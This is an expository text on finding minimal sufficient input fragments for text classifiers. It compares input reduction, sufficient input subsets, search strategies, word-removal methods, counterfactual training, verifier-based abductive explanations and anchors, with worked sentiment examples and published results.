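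The argument fails with three labels. Suppose a model predicts "neutral" for a fragment. Deleting one word leaves "neutral" at 0.40, "contradiction" at 0.45 and "entailment" at 0.15, so the prediction changes. Deleting a different word leaves "neutral" at 0.38 and the other two labels at 0.31 each, so the prediction stays the same. The loop picks the first deletion because it leaves "neutral" with the higher probability, then stops because the label has changed, although it could have removed the other word without changing the prediction.

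SNLI has three labels, and SQuAD and VQA have many more candidate answers, so exact scores would not have guaranteed 1-minimal fragments in any of the main 2018 experiments. A program that computes exact importance has already run the model on every single-word deletion, so it can guarantee 1-minimality without extra runs by checking all of the resulting labels before it stops.

When the program uses gradient estimates, the reduced input isn't guaranteed to be minimal, even with two labels. The program tests only the deletions that the estimates favour, which may not include the least damaging one. Feng and colleagues used gradients throughout, and their beam search considers only one deletion once four or fewer words remain. Their fragments were so short that the decision to stop usually depended on a single failed deletion.

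If their estimates matched an exhaustive search, as they reported, the shortcut made little difference to their results, but the problem with extra labels remains. A final check would show whether a particular fragment is minimal. The program deletes each remaining word in turn and, if the label stays the same, continues from the shorter text.

### Why "not bad" may be unnecessary

Sometimes deleting any single word from a fragment changes the prediction, but deleting the whole fragment does not. Suppose a sentiment model has a bias of +0.3 and weights of −0.5 for "not" and −2.0 for "bad". To handle negation, it adds 4.0 when both words occur. "Not bad" then scores +1.8, which is positive. Deleting "not" lowers the score to −1.7 and deleting "bad" lowers it to −0.2, so either deletion makes the prediction negative, but deleting both words leaves a positive score of +0.3.

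| Text | Total | Confidence in "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1.8 | 0.858 | Positive |
| not | −0.2 | 0.450 | Negative |
| bad | −1.7 | 0.154 | Negative |
| (empty) | 0.3 | 0.574 | Positive |

Input reduction first deletes "bad", the less important of the two words. The prediction changes to "negative", so the program puts "bad" back and returns "not bad". Deleting "not" instead would also have changed the prediction, so "not bad" is 1-minimal. But it is not subset-minimal, because the model also labels an empty text "positive".

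The two words still matter because they raise the model's confidence from 0.574 to 0.858. If the user requires a confidence of at least 0.8 instead of just the same label, the empty text no longer qualifies, and "not bad" becomes subset-minimal. A claim that a fragment is minimal therefore needs to state the standard the fragment has to meet.

A 1-minimal fragment can fail to be subset-minimal only because adding a word can make a sufficient set insufficient, as adding "not" to the empty text does here. If that never happened and some smaller part of a fragment were sufficient, that part would stay sufficient after adding back all but one of the fragment's other words. The program could then have removed the one word left out, so the fragment would not have been 1-minimal.

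Guaranteed explanations always meet this condition, because if fixing two features guarantees a label whatever values the others take, fixing a third cannot undo the guarantee. Removing features one at a time until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee therefore produces a subset-minimal explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes this approach with neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove whether a prediction holds across a range of inputs. Each proof can take far longer than running the model once.

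Even a subset-minimal fragment can be longer than necessary. For example, with the bias changed to −0.5, so that an empty text is negative, and the word "superb" added with a weight of 1.2, the text "superb, not bad" has a confidence of 0.900 (ignoring the comma). Deleting "superb" leaves 0.731, deleting "bad" leaves 0.550 and deleting "not" leaves 0.214. The loop deletes "superb" and stops at "not bad", although "superb" alone would have kept the prediction positive, with a confidence of 0.668. The beam search that Feng and colleagues used would not have found "superb" either, because it considers only one deletion from a text this short.

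*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) measures this kind of excess. In it, small language models try to find a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision, using an exact checker to test whether a proposed set is sufficient. The "surplus" is the size of the returned set minus the size of the smallest sufficient set. One method returned a minimal set every time and still had a positive surplus, because a decision can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

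### Deleting everything, then rebuilding

Carter and colleagues find their sufficient input subsets with a procedure that continues past the first failure. The user chooses a label and a confidence threshold, τ, and the procedure runs only on inputs that already meet the threshold. It masks features instead of deleting them. In a text, it replaces a word's embedding with the average embedding.

1. Mask the feature whose loss leaves confidence highest. Repeat until nothing is left unmasked, even if confidence falls below τ on the way, and record the order.
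2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop as soon as confidence reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
3. Set that subset aside by masking it permanently. If the rest of the input still has a confidence of at least τ, return to step 1 with the remaining features.
4. Otherwise, return all the subsets found.

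(The published pseudocode omits the last subset from the list it returns. This must be a slip, because an input with one subset would then appear to have none.)

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the output. The first is that masking any single feature of a returned subset takes confidence below τ. They describe this as approximate minimality, and it is the same property as being 1-minimal, with masking in place of deletion. Rebuilding stops at the first set whose confidence reaches τ, so the previous set, which has one feature fewer, is below τ. That smaller set had the highest confidence of all the single removals, so the others are below τ too. The proof holds for any number of labels because the threshold applies to the same confidence that determines the order of removal.

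By the first proposition, the subset is also the smallest sufficient one that the program tested while masking, but there may be smaller ones it never tested. Suppose A, B and C together reach the threshold, no pair of them does, and A alone does. If the program masks A first, it then tests B and C individually but never A, so it returns all three words.

The algorithm does not guarantee the smallest possible subset, although *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which applies the method to models that work with code, says its criteria ensure that each subset has "a minimum number of features". The proof also requires the exact confidence after every possible removal, so it does not automatically cover gradient-based versions such as Batched Gradient SIS, which Carter and colleagues used in their later work on images.

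The second proposition is that masking all the returned subsets together lowers confidence below τ. The combined subsets are therefore a flipping deletion, again with words masked instead of deleted and confidence falling below τ instead of the label changing. This may not be the smallest such set, since it contains every word from every subset.

A handwritten 9 shows why the program masks every pixel before it starts to rebuild. With τ at 0.7, the network's confidence that the digit was a 9 fell below the threshold partway through the masking, then rose above it again as more pixels were masked. Stopping at the first drop would have produced an unnecessarily large subset. The program continued to the end and found a smaller one, with a confidence of 0.704, whose shape Carter and colleagues considered easier to interpret.

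Input reduction stops the first time a deletion changes the prediction. Continuing to an empty text would usually take little compute, because few words are left by then. From a three-word fragment it takes at most six runs of the model, and in the "not bad" example it would show that the empty text is sufficient.

The SIS procedure returns no subset if the fully masked input already meets the threshold. This would happen with "not bad" at a threshold of 0.5, assuming that a masked word adds nothing to the total. Carter and colleagues argue that when a model reaches the same decision for the average input, the decision is a kind of default, and it is hard to say which part of a particular text is responsible. An empty result lets the user recognize such a case. It doesn't explain the rise in confidence from 0.574 to 0.858, but the user can raise the threshold to investigate that.

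For an input with p features, the full procedure takes about p²/2 model runs to mask everything once. Each further subset requires another pass over the remaining features, so finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k runs. For a 200-word review with three subsets, that could mean about 60,000 runs. The runs within one step are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them as a batch, which reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

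### Finding more than one fragment

The SIS procedure can also show that a text has more than one sufficient fragment. For "superb acting and a moving story", with a threshold of 0.5, it first returns "superb". Without that word, the text still has a confidence of 0.858, so the procedure searches again and returns "moving". It then stops because the remaining words, "acting and a story", reach only 0.450.

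The threshold affects these subsets too. At 0.85, "superb" is still sufficient by itself, but "moving" is not, and the second subset grows to "moving", "acting" and "story".

To get a similar list from input reduction, a user can delete the reduced input from the full text and, if the label stays the same, run the procedure again. The beam search that Feng and colleagues used also reveals alternatives, because it often found several fragments of the same minimum length. A user who is shown only one of them can't tell that the choice was arbitrary.

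The number of subsets depends on the data. Carter and colleagues found one or two in most beer reviews, three in at least one review, and generally only one in DNA sequences. They allow each feature to appear in at most one subset, which keeps the list short and the search manageable.

This requirement can leave out words that matter as much as the ones listed. Suppose a review contains "funny", "clever" and "warm", each with a weight of 1.0, and the bias is −1.5. Any two of these words make the review positive, at 0.622, while one alone leaves it negative, at 0.378. There are three minimal sufficient pairs, but the procedure returns only one. If it returns "funny" and "clever", the search ends because "warm" is not sufficient alone. The output then omits "warm", even though it has the same weight as the other two.

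Carter and colleagues' second proposition proves that the model no longer reaches its decision without the returned subsets. This does not establish their stronger claim that the values responsible for the decision must lie within those subsets, because evidence outside them may also have contributed, as "warm" illustrates. Listing every overlapping subset instead is impractical for long texts because the number can grow very quickly. If a review had ten equally weighted words and the prediction needed any five of them, the review would have 252 minimal subsets.

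### Other ways to search

The order in which a program removes words affects how long its fragments are. Carter and colleagues compared four orderings on beer reviews, using the same rebuilding step and thresholds. One ordering came from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

| How the program orders the words | Median share of text kept | Largest share kept |
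|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, rescored after each removal (SIS) | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Leave-one-out, scored once | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

In a 200-word review, these medians would be about 8, 10, 14 and 15 words. Scoring the words once, as the TextAttack recipe does, would add about two words but save most of the computation. The other two orderings sometimes needed nearly the whole review.

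A program can also start with no words and add them. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) describes a greedy version that adds the most promising feature at each step until the set reaches a chosen size. Such a search can miss words that raise confidence only in combination. In the model with a bias of −0.5, confidence in "positive" is 0.378 for an empty text. Adding "not" lowers it to 0.269 and adding "bad" lowers it to 0.076, so neither looks worth adding, although the two together raise it to 0.731. Carter and colleagues chose a backward search partly because it tests words together from the start. But the forward search does better on "superb, not bad", because it picks "superb" at the first step.

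Beam search makes a forward search less likely to discard a useful word too early. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) keeps several candidate sets at each size and extends each by one feature. It also records the best set of every size, so a user can see how much each additional feature helps. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search on text to build the word ranking that scores best on sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

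The broadest comparison of search methods for text is in Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They fixed the share of words to keep at 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% and searched for the words that best preserved the model's confidence. This differs slightly from input reduction, which keeps the label fixed and tries to shorten the text. They tested BERT classifiers on six datasets and usually limited each method to 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation.

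Their simplest search tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. Their own method, parallel local search, runs ten searches from different random starting sets. Each search swaps some of the kept words for hidden ones and accepts the new set only if it scores better. The table gives average sufficiency scores in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Dataset | LIME | Taylor search | Random search | Parallel local search |
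|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 | 6.91 | −1.54 | −1.65 |
| BoolQ | 2.15 | 6.01 | −0.58 | −1.17 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 | −4.55 | −17.05 | −20.76 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | 4.17 | −1.51 | −2.04 |
| MultiRC | −5.20 | 7.54 | −7.42 | −10.17 |
| SST-2 | 1.98 | 0.09 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its advantage ranged from 0.11 points on SNLI, where texts average 24 words, to 3.71 points on Evidence Inference, where they average 482. For SST-2, they used only sentences short enough to test every possible set, and both random search and parallel local search matched the best achievable score.

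They did not test greedy deletion. The closest method they tested is Taylor search, a beam search that uses gradients to choose which hidden word to restore and which kept word to hide. It did worse than random search on all six datasets, which is a reason to doubt that gradient estimates are as reliable for BERT as Feng and colleagues found them to be for recurrent networks. But this is only indirect evidence about input reduction, because Taylor search starts from a random fragment with most of the words already hidden, where gradients may be a poor guide, while input reduction starts from the full text.

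The budget would also affect any direct comparison. With 1,000 runs, exact greedy deletion can finish on a text of up to 44 words. A 482-word text would take more than 116,000 runs. The gradient version would need 482 forward passes and 482 backward passes, which just fits. On shorter documents, a program could use the remaining passes for a local search starting from the greedy result. Random search would be a useful control, because if a greedy method can't beat it with the same number of runs, there is little reason to think the greedy method has found a particularly small fragment.

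For short questions, a program can find the smallest fragment by exhaustive search. It tests the empty question, then every single word, then every pair, and so on, until the model gives its original answer. If two words of a 12-word question are enough, this takes at most 79 runs of the model. Exact greedy deletion takes up to 78 runs on the same question and may not find the smallest fragment. Exhaustive search takes many more runs when the smallest fragment is longer, up to 1,586 if it has five of the 12 words.

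## What does it mean to remove a word?

Whether a fragment is sufficient depends on what the model receives in place of the other words. Feng and colleagues deleted them, and Carter and colleagues replaced them with an average embedding. In their searches, Hase and colleagues left the words in place but prevented the network from using them. A fragment that preserves the prediction under one of these methods may not preserve it under another.

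### Six ways to remove three words

Suppose we want to know whether "superb" is sufficient for the label "positive" in the review "The acting is superb". There are at least six ways to remove the other three words.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delete and close the gap | "superb" as the first and only word |
| Mask token | Three copies of a special symbol, then "superb" |
| Zero or average embedding | Three neutral lists of numbers, then the embedding of "superb" |
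| Attention mask | All four words, with the first three hidden from the network |
| Average over plausible fillers | Sentences such as "The food was superb", one at a time |
| All possible fillers | Every four-word text that ends in "superb" |

Deletion changes the positions of the remaining words, so "superb" moves from fourth place to first. It can also make separated words adjacent. Deleting "dull but" from "not dull but superb" leaves "not superb", which reverses the meaning, while the other methods keep the two words apart. Deletion also shortens the text, whereas masking keeps its length. Length is a clue to the label in SNLI, so masking a hypothesis preserves some evidence that deletion removes.

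Models such as BERT learn about the mask token in pretraining, by predicting hidden words. Testing "superb" alone means masking 75% of the review, but pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, and a model is likely to forget the mask token during later training on a classification task.

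Zero and average embeddings are lists of numbers that don't belong to any word. Feng and colleagues mixed two kinds of removal. They used gradients to estimate the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, but their program then deleted the word.

Attention masks work only in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models. A transformer represents each word by combining information from other positions in the text, and the attention mask marks which positions it can use. Setting a word's entry in the mask to 0 hides that word without changing the positions of the other words.

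The last two methods give the classifier complete texts. In one, a language model such as BERT proposes plausible words for the gaps, and the program averages the classifier's probabilities over the completed texts, giving more weight to the more likely ones. These fillers can restore what the program was supposed to remove. If the missing word is "superb", for example, the language model may complete "The acting is" with "great". The other method tests all possible fillers and is much stricter, because a single completion that changes the label shows that the fragment is not sufficient.

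### The influence of the random seed

Most ways of removing words produce out-of-distribution inputs. Earlier researchers had objected that if accuracy falls after a removal, either the missing information or the unfamiliar input could be responsible. Hase and colleagues don't find this persuasive for a single trained model. They argue that the cause is clear, since replacing some words changed the prediction. Asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

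Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data about that word as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, the prediction depends more on other factors, such as the network's random initialisation and the designer's choice of settings. The explanation then conveys something different from what people expect. Hase and colleagues call this mismatch social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

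One illustration uses a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. A program measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and recording how far the model's confidence falls. Since each input is one word, every word is compared with the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data.

As a made-up example, suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the lone mask token 0.50. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45. If the same training with another random seed produces a model that gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is only 0.05. The word would then look almost irrelevant, even though both models give it the same probability.

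Input reduction has the same problem when it compares a one-word review with an empty one, because ordinary training data contains no empty reviews. Longpre and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since changing only the random seed usually changed the reduced question. But the seed can also affect what a model learns about complete questions, so we can't tell how much of this change comes from unfamiliar inputs.

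### Comparing the replacements

Hase and colleagues tested which removal methods disturb a model least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each method and measured accuracy. The choice of tokens did not depend on the removal method, so they attributed differences in accuracy to the method.

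Attention masks and mask tokens worked best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, the gaps were up to 5.48 and 4.72 points. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masks for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over plausible fillers was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

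The result for averaging may be misleading. For the other methods, the researchers tried ten random removals on each text and took the majority prediction, but they tried only one for averaging because it is more than ten times slower. If each attempt removes 80% of the tokens at random, a given token has about an 89% chance of remaining in at least one of ten attempts. The majority vote therefore drew on much more of the text than the single attempt did.

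The experiment also removed tokens at random, whereas input reduction searches for fragments that keep the prediction. A method that works well on random fragments may produce strange results on those the search finds.

### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on fragments too, so that reduced inputs resemble its training data. Their method, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every example to the training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random.

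A training fragment can keep its original label even if the decisive word is missing. "The acting is" will appear with both labels, because some of the original reviews ended in "superb" and others in "dreadful". The model can then learn to give each label a probability that matches how often it occurs with the visible words. The penalty that Feng and colleagues used instead pushed the model towards equal probabilities for all labels, whatever words the fragment contained.

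The extra training improved BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between deletion, mask tokens, zero embeddings and attention masks. The only significant gap left was 2.23 points, between attention masks and zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were missing.

Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The next table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the change in training, along with sufficiency scores for the best fragments that parallel local search found. Both are in percentage points, and lower sufficiency scores are better.

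| Dataset | Accuracy on complete texts | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.65 → 14.16 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −1.17 → −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −20.76 → −20.33 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −2.04 → −3.66 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −10.17 → −9.77 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.68 |

On SNLI, the standard model was slightly more confident on its best fragments than on complete texts. The model trained on masked copies was about 14 points less confident on them. The change on SST-2 was smaller but in the same direction, while scores on the four datasets with longer documents stayed about the same or improved. Much of the standard model's high confidence on SNLI fragments may therefore come from never having trained on fragments. These scores measure confidence, though, so they don't show how many fragments would have kept the label.

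### Is it still the same model?

Counterfactual training changes the network, so its explanations describe a different model from the one standard training would have produced. Hase and colleagues had made much the same argument against the earlier objection to unfamiliar inputs.

Hase and colleagues reply that developers can use the newly trained model for the task, so the explanations describe the model that people use. Two earlier proposals do not allow this. One removes supposedly important words from the whole dataset and retrains a model to see how much accuracy falls, and the other trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues also argue that it would be a mistake to prefer a standard model for its explanations' higher scores if those scores come from its accidental behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

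Their reply works for a developer who has yet to train a classifier, but not for an auditor who has to explain one already in use. It also doesn't help someone who uses input reduction as a stress test, since the test is meant to find out how the existing model behaves on damaged text.

Training on random fragments may also leave a model poorly prepared for the fragments that a search selects. Hase and colleagues estimate that training on selected fragments could take up to 1,000 times as many model runs. When they did this only in the last round of training, the scores sometimes resembled those of standard models. They do not claim that counterfactual training entirely removes the influence of the random seed.

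Madsen and colleagues tested a similar remedy more thoroughly. They masked half the texts in each training batch, each at a random rate between 0% and 100%, and left the other half intact. On 16 classification datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way performed as well as normally trained ones on complete texts. The training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model were unstable on two synthetic datasets.

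One check used texts with every word masked, which left only their length. A model should still do at least as well as always choosing the most common label would. Normally trained models did worse than this baseline, while the models trained with masking matched it.

A second check compared the network's internal activity on masked test texts and on randomly masked texts from the validation set. Madsen and colleagues masked the test texts in the order given by different explanation methods, which partly answers the concern about selected fragments. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing does not prove that an input resembles the model's training data, because the test could have missed a difference.

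Their results also bear on Feng and colleagues' gradient estimate. One experiment masked the supposedly most important words first and measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking, so a random order scores 0. On SST-2, leave-one-out importance scored 51.6, while the signed product of embedding and gradient scored −3.7, slightly worse than random. On a synthetic question-answering dataset, the scores were 40.2 and 19.7. Input reduction has to identify the least important words rather than the most important, but these scores are a further reason to avoid the estimate with newer models.

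This kind of training relies on a mask token, so it doesn't transfer directly to language models that generate text from left to right. For those models, Madsen and colleagues suggest that a prompt could explain that parts of the text are redacted. Neither they nor Hase and colleagues ran input reduction on their newly trained models, so it's unclear how much longer the reduced inputs would become.

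### A guarantee for every filler

A guarantee over all possible fillers removes the need to choose a neutral stand-in. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) introduced the approach for models such as neural networks, by representing the model as a set of logical constraints and looking for features that force the prediction. In Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, the definition has two parts. For a classifier φ and an input x, a set of features H is an abductive explanation if:

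- φ(x′) = φ(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on all the features in H, and
- no proper subset of H has this property.

The simple sentiment model shows how strict this is. In "The acting is superb", the weights are 2.5 for "superb", 0.2 for "acting" and 0 for the other two words. With the bias of −0.5, the total is 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.900 in "positive". Input reduction leaves only "superb", with a confidence of 0.881. But if "Tedious and never" fills the other three positions, with weights of −2.5 for "tedious" and 0 for "and" and "never", the total is −0.5. The confidence in "positive" falls to 0.378, so the model predicts "negative". The word "superb" is therefore sufficient when the other words are deleted, but not when these words replace them.

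Adding more of the original words to the explanation doesn't help. Even if only "The" can change, replacing it with "tedious" lowers the total to −0.3. The same happens if only "is" or only "acting" can change. The only guaranteed explanation is therefore the entire sentence, which doesn't show which words matter.

Restricting the allowed changes makes shorter explanations possible. Cavalcante and Rocha study a linear model that classifies documents by their own words and the words of linked documents. They consider only the removal of words already present. The worst case is easy to calculate for this model, because among the words outside the explanation, all those that support the label disappear and all those that oppose it stay.

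We can apply this to "superb acting and a moving, if tedious, story", which has a total of 1.8. The program starts with all the words fixed and tries to free each one in turn, allowing it to be either present or absent. The word stays free if the lowest possible total is still positive.

| Word | Lowest possible total if it is free | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| superb | −0.7 | Fix it again |
| acting | 1.6 | Leave it free |
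| and, a | 1.6 | Leave them free |
| moving | −0.4 | Fix it again |
| if | 1.6 | Leave it free |
| tedious | 1.6 | Leave it free |
| story | 1.5 | Leave it free |

The explanation consists of the words "superb" and "moving". Deleting any combination of the other words leaves the prediction "positive". Input reduction would instead delete "tedious" first and stop at "superb", although "superb" and "tedious" together produce the opposite label.

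### Replacing the model call with a verifier

Neural networks have no such simple formula for the worst case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, which calls a verifier at each step where input reduction would run the model.

1. Start with every feature fixed at its original value.
2. Free one feature and run the verifier to check whether any values of the free features could change the prediction.
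3. If none could, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one test, then return the fixed features.

The loop resembles input reduction, but each check covers every text that can be made by filling the free positions, whereas input reduction runs the model on one shortened text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the three free positions in "The acting is superb" allow 27 trillion texts. One pass through the features is enough for a subset-minimal result.

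A verifier calculates limits on the network's output, so it doesn't have to test the texts one at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and two classes. They fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first vary from 0 to 1. The first unit in the hidden layer multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Repeating this calculation through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for the first class and between 46 and 55 for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so fixing those two inputs guarantees the second class.

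To save time on larger networks, verifiers often calculate limits that are wider than necessary. If the resulting ranges overlap, the verifier may be unable to prove that a set is sufficient even when it is. The loop then keeps features that it could have freed, so the explanation is still guaranteed but may be longer than it needs to be.

### Anchors

A user may be satisfied with a fragment that is sufficient for most fillers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed *Anchors* for this case. An anchor is a rule, such as "the text contains 'superb'", that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when other parts of the input change. The method works with any model because it only involves sampling changed inputs and recording the predictions. In a user study, people shown anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new examples more accurately, and with less effort, than people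 shown linear explanations or none.

The main measure is precision, which is how often a changed text that contains the anchor keeps the original label. Coverage is the share of all changed texts that contain the anchor, so a shorter anchor usually has higher coverage.

Suppose we keep "superb" in "The acting is superb" and replace the other words with sampled fillers. The model's confidence in "positive" stays at 0.95 for 90% of the fillers and drops to 0.10 for the other 10%. The average confidence is 0.865, so "superb" passes a test based on the average. Its precision as an anchor is 0.90, so whether it qualifies depends on the user's threshold. It is not an abductive explanation, because some fillers change the label.

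Precision depends on which fillers the program samples. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, tested how often high-precision anchors guarantee that the prediction won't change. They extracted anchors from small sentiment networks, using a language model to generate the changes, and then used a verifier to check whether the prediction could change when the other words' embeddings varied within a limited region around their original values.

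| Network | Dataset | Average precision | Share of anchors with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two measures can differ this much because one exception in a thousand hardly affects precision but is enough to break a guarantee. La Malfa and colleagues built each region as a box around the embeddings of a word's 15 or 25 nearest neighbours. Such a box also contains points that aren't the embedding of any word, so some of the failures may involve inputs that nobody could type. They acknowledge that anchors were never meant to provide this kind of guarantee, and their method can add the fewest words an anchor needs to provide one.

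### How far the guarantees reach

Guaranteed explanations take much more computation than reduced inputs, and how hard they are to compute depends on the type of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models.

| Model | Checking whether a set is sufficient | Deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists |
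|---|---|---|
| One linear model | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear models or of decision trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For the other classes in the table, no known algorithm is fast on every case, and most researchers believe that none exists. A single counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient, but proving that none exist may require an enormous search. The problems in the bottom right cell are harder still, because the program has to search through possible sets and rule out counterexamples for each.

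These results apply to very simple models. A single linear classifier that counts words is easy to explain in this sense, but combining the votes of just two linear models makes the problem intractable. For ensembles of a few decision trees, several types of explanation take only polynomial time.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that a single verification query is NP-complete for neural networks, and the deletion loop makes one query per feature. Finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes as infeasible even for toy examples. Most methods therefore look for subset-minimal explanations instead, but the paper says that even these are limited to relatively small models.

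Those are worst cases, and small text networks can be more manageable. La Malfa and colleagues found smallest explanations with guarantees for tweets and film reviews of up to 100 words, using fully connected and convolutional networks. Their experiments used 40 selected texts.

One of their algorithms uses hitting sets. Whenever the verifier finds a changed text that gets a different label, the program records which words changed. Any valid explanation must include at least one of those words. The program proposes the smallest set that contains at least one word from every recorded change, checks it with the verifier and repeats until the check succeeds. The basic version often had trouble finishing, so they added a faster search for counterexamples that change only a few words.

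The changes also had to be limited, because otherwise the guaranteed explanation would usually be the entire text, as in "The acting is superb". Even small changes to the embeddings can have this effect. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation included every word when each embedding could move by a distance of 0.1.

*FAME* (2026) also studies explanations that are guaranteed only within a set distance of the original input. For text, such a guarantee covers replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, and this training places words that indicate the same label close together. The neighbours of a positive word are therefore mostly positive, so a guarantee may never cover the replacement a reader would consider most important, such as "never" in place of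 "truly".

To reduce the computation the proofs require, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge parts of the network that behave similarly, producing a smaller network whose output ranges enclose those of the original. Any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, though it may include unnecessary features. Their program then restores the merged parts in stages, which shrinks the explanation. They report that this method produces smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification methods.

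Another approach builds the explanation into the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to output a prediction together with a set of features meant to be sufficient for it. During training, a second pass keeps those features and changes the others. The network is rewarded for repeating its prediction and for choosing a small set. This avoids a separate search for each input. But because training only samples the possible changes, it encourages the network to choose sufficient features without proving that they are sufficient, so users who need a guarantee would still have to check the result.

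Neural additive models are an exception to the complexity results. They run a separate small network on each feature and add up the outputs, so the worst change to one feature doesn't depend on the others. A program can rank the features by how much each could weaken the prediction, then find the smallest guaranteed explanation using a number of further queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features. However, the features cannot interact, so if each word is a feature, the model cannot learn that "bad" means something different after "not".

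## What has reduction shown about particular classifiers?

A reduced input describes only one prediction. To learn about the classifier, researchers reduce many texts and look for recurring fragments, or test the fragments on other models and new data.

### Two networks that rate the smell of beer

Carter and colleagues used sufficient input subsets to compare two networks that read beer reviews and predicted each reviewer's rating for aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. One was a recurrent network. The other was a convolutional network, which scans the text through a small window, here three words wide. The two were about equally accurate on 7,000 test reviews, where the recurrent network's predictions had a correlation of 0.756 with the real ratings and the convolutional network's had a correlation of 0.741.

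They counted a predicted rating of at least 0.85 as a positive decision and extracted the sufficient subsets for each network's positive decisions. A clustering program then grouped subsets that shared many words. The table shows some of the clusters.

| Most frequent subsets in the cluster | Share from the recurrent network |
|---|---|
| delicious | 0% |
| very nice | 0% |
| rich chocolate; very rich | 20% |
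| great; amazing; wonderful | 21% |
| pumpkin pie | 24% |
| best smelling; pineapple mango | 47% |
| complex aroma | 70% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network learned short patterns, many of them general praise, and was therefore worse at distinguishing praise for a beer's aroma from praise for its taste or look. For example, "delicious", which describes taste, was sufficient by itself 56 times, always for the convolutional network.

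The rest of the table suggests a smaller difference. The recurrent network supplied a majority of only the "complex aroma" cluster, so most of the subsets that formed clusters came from the convolutional network, perhaps because very short fragments repeat more often. The convolutional network's share of the "great" cluster is almost the same as its share of the "rich chocolate" cluster. Both networks used general praise and specific flavours, but a few phrases were sufficient only for the convolutional network.

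Some of the evidence for low ratings had little to do with smell. "Budweiser" was sufficient by itself 22 times, and 79% of the subsets in its cluster came from the convolutional network. "Adjunct", a brewer's term for grains such as rice that replace some of the malt, was sufficient 42 times, always for that network. The recurrent network had a similar cluster of negative subsets built around "rice". These words may predict ratings well on a website for beer enthusiasts, but they could lead to a wrong prediction when a reviewer writes that a beer smells much better than Budweiser.

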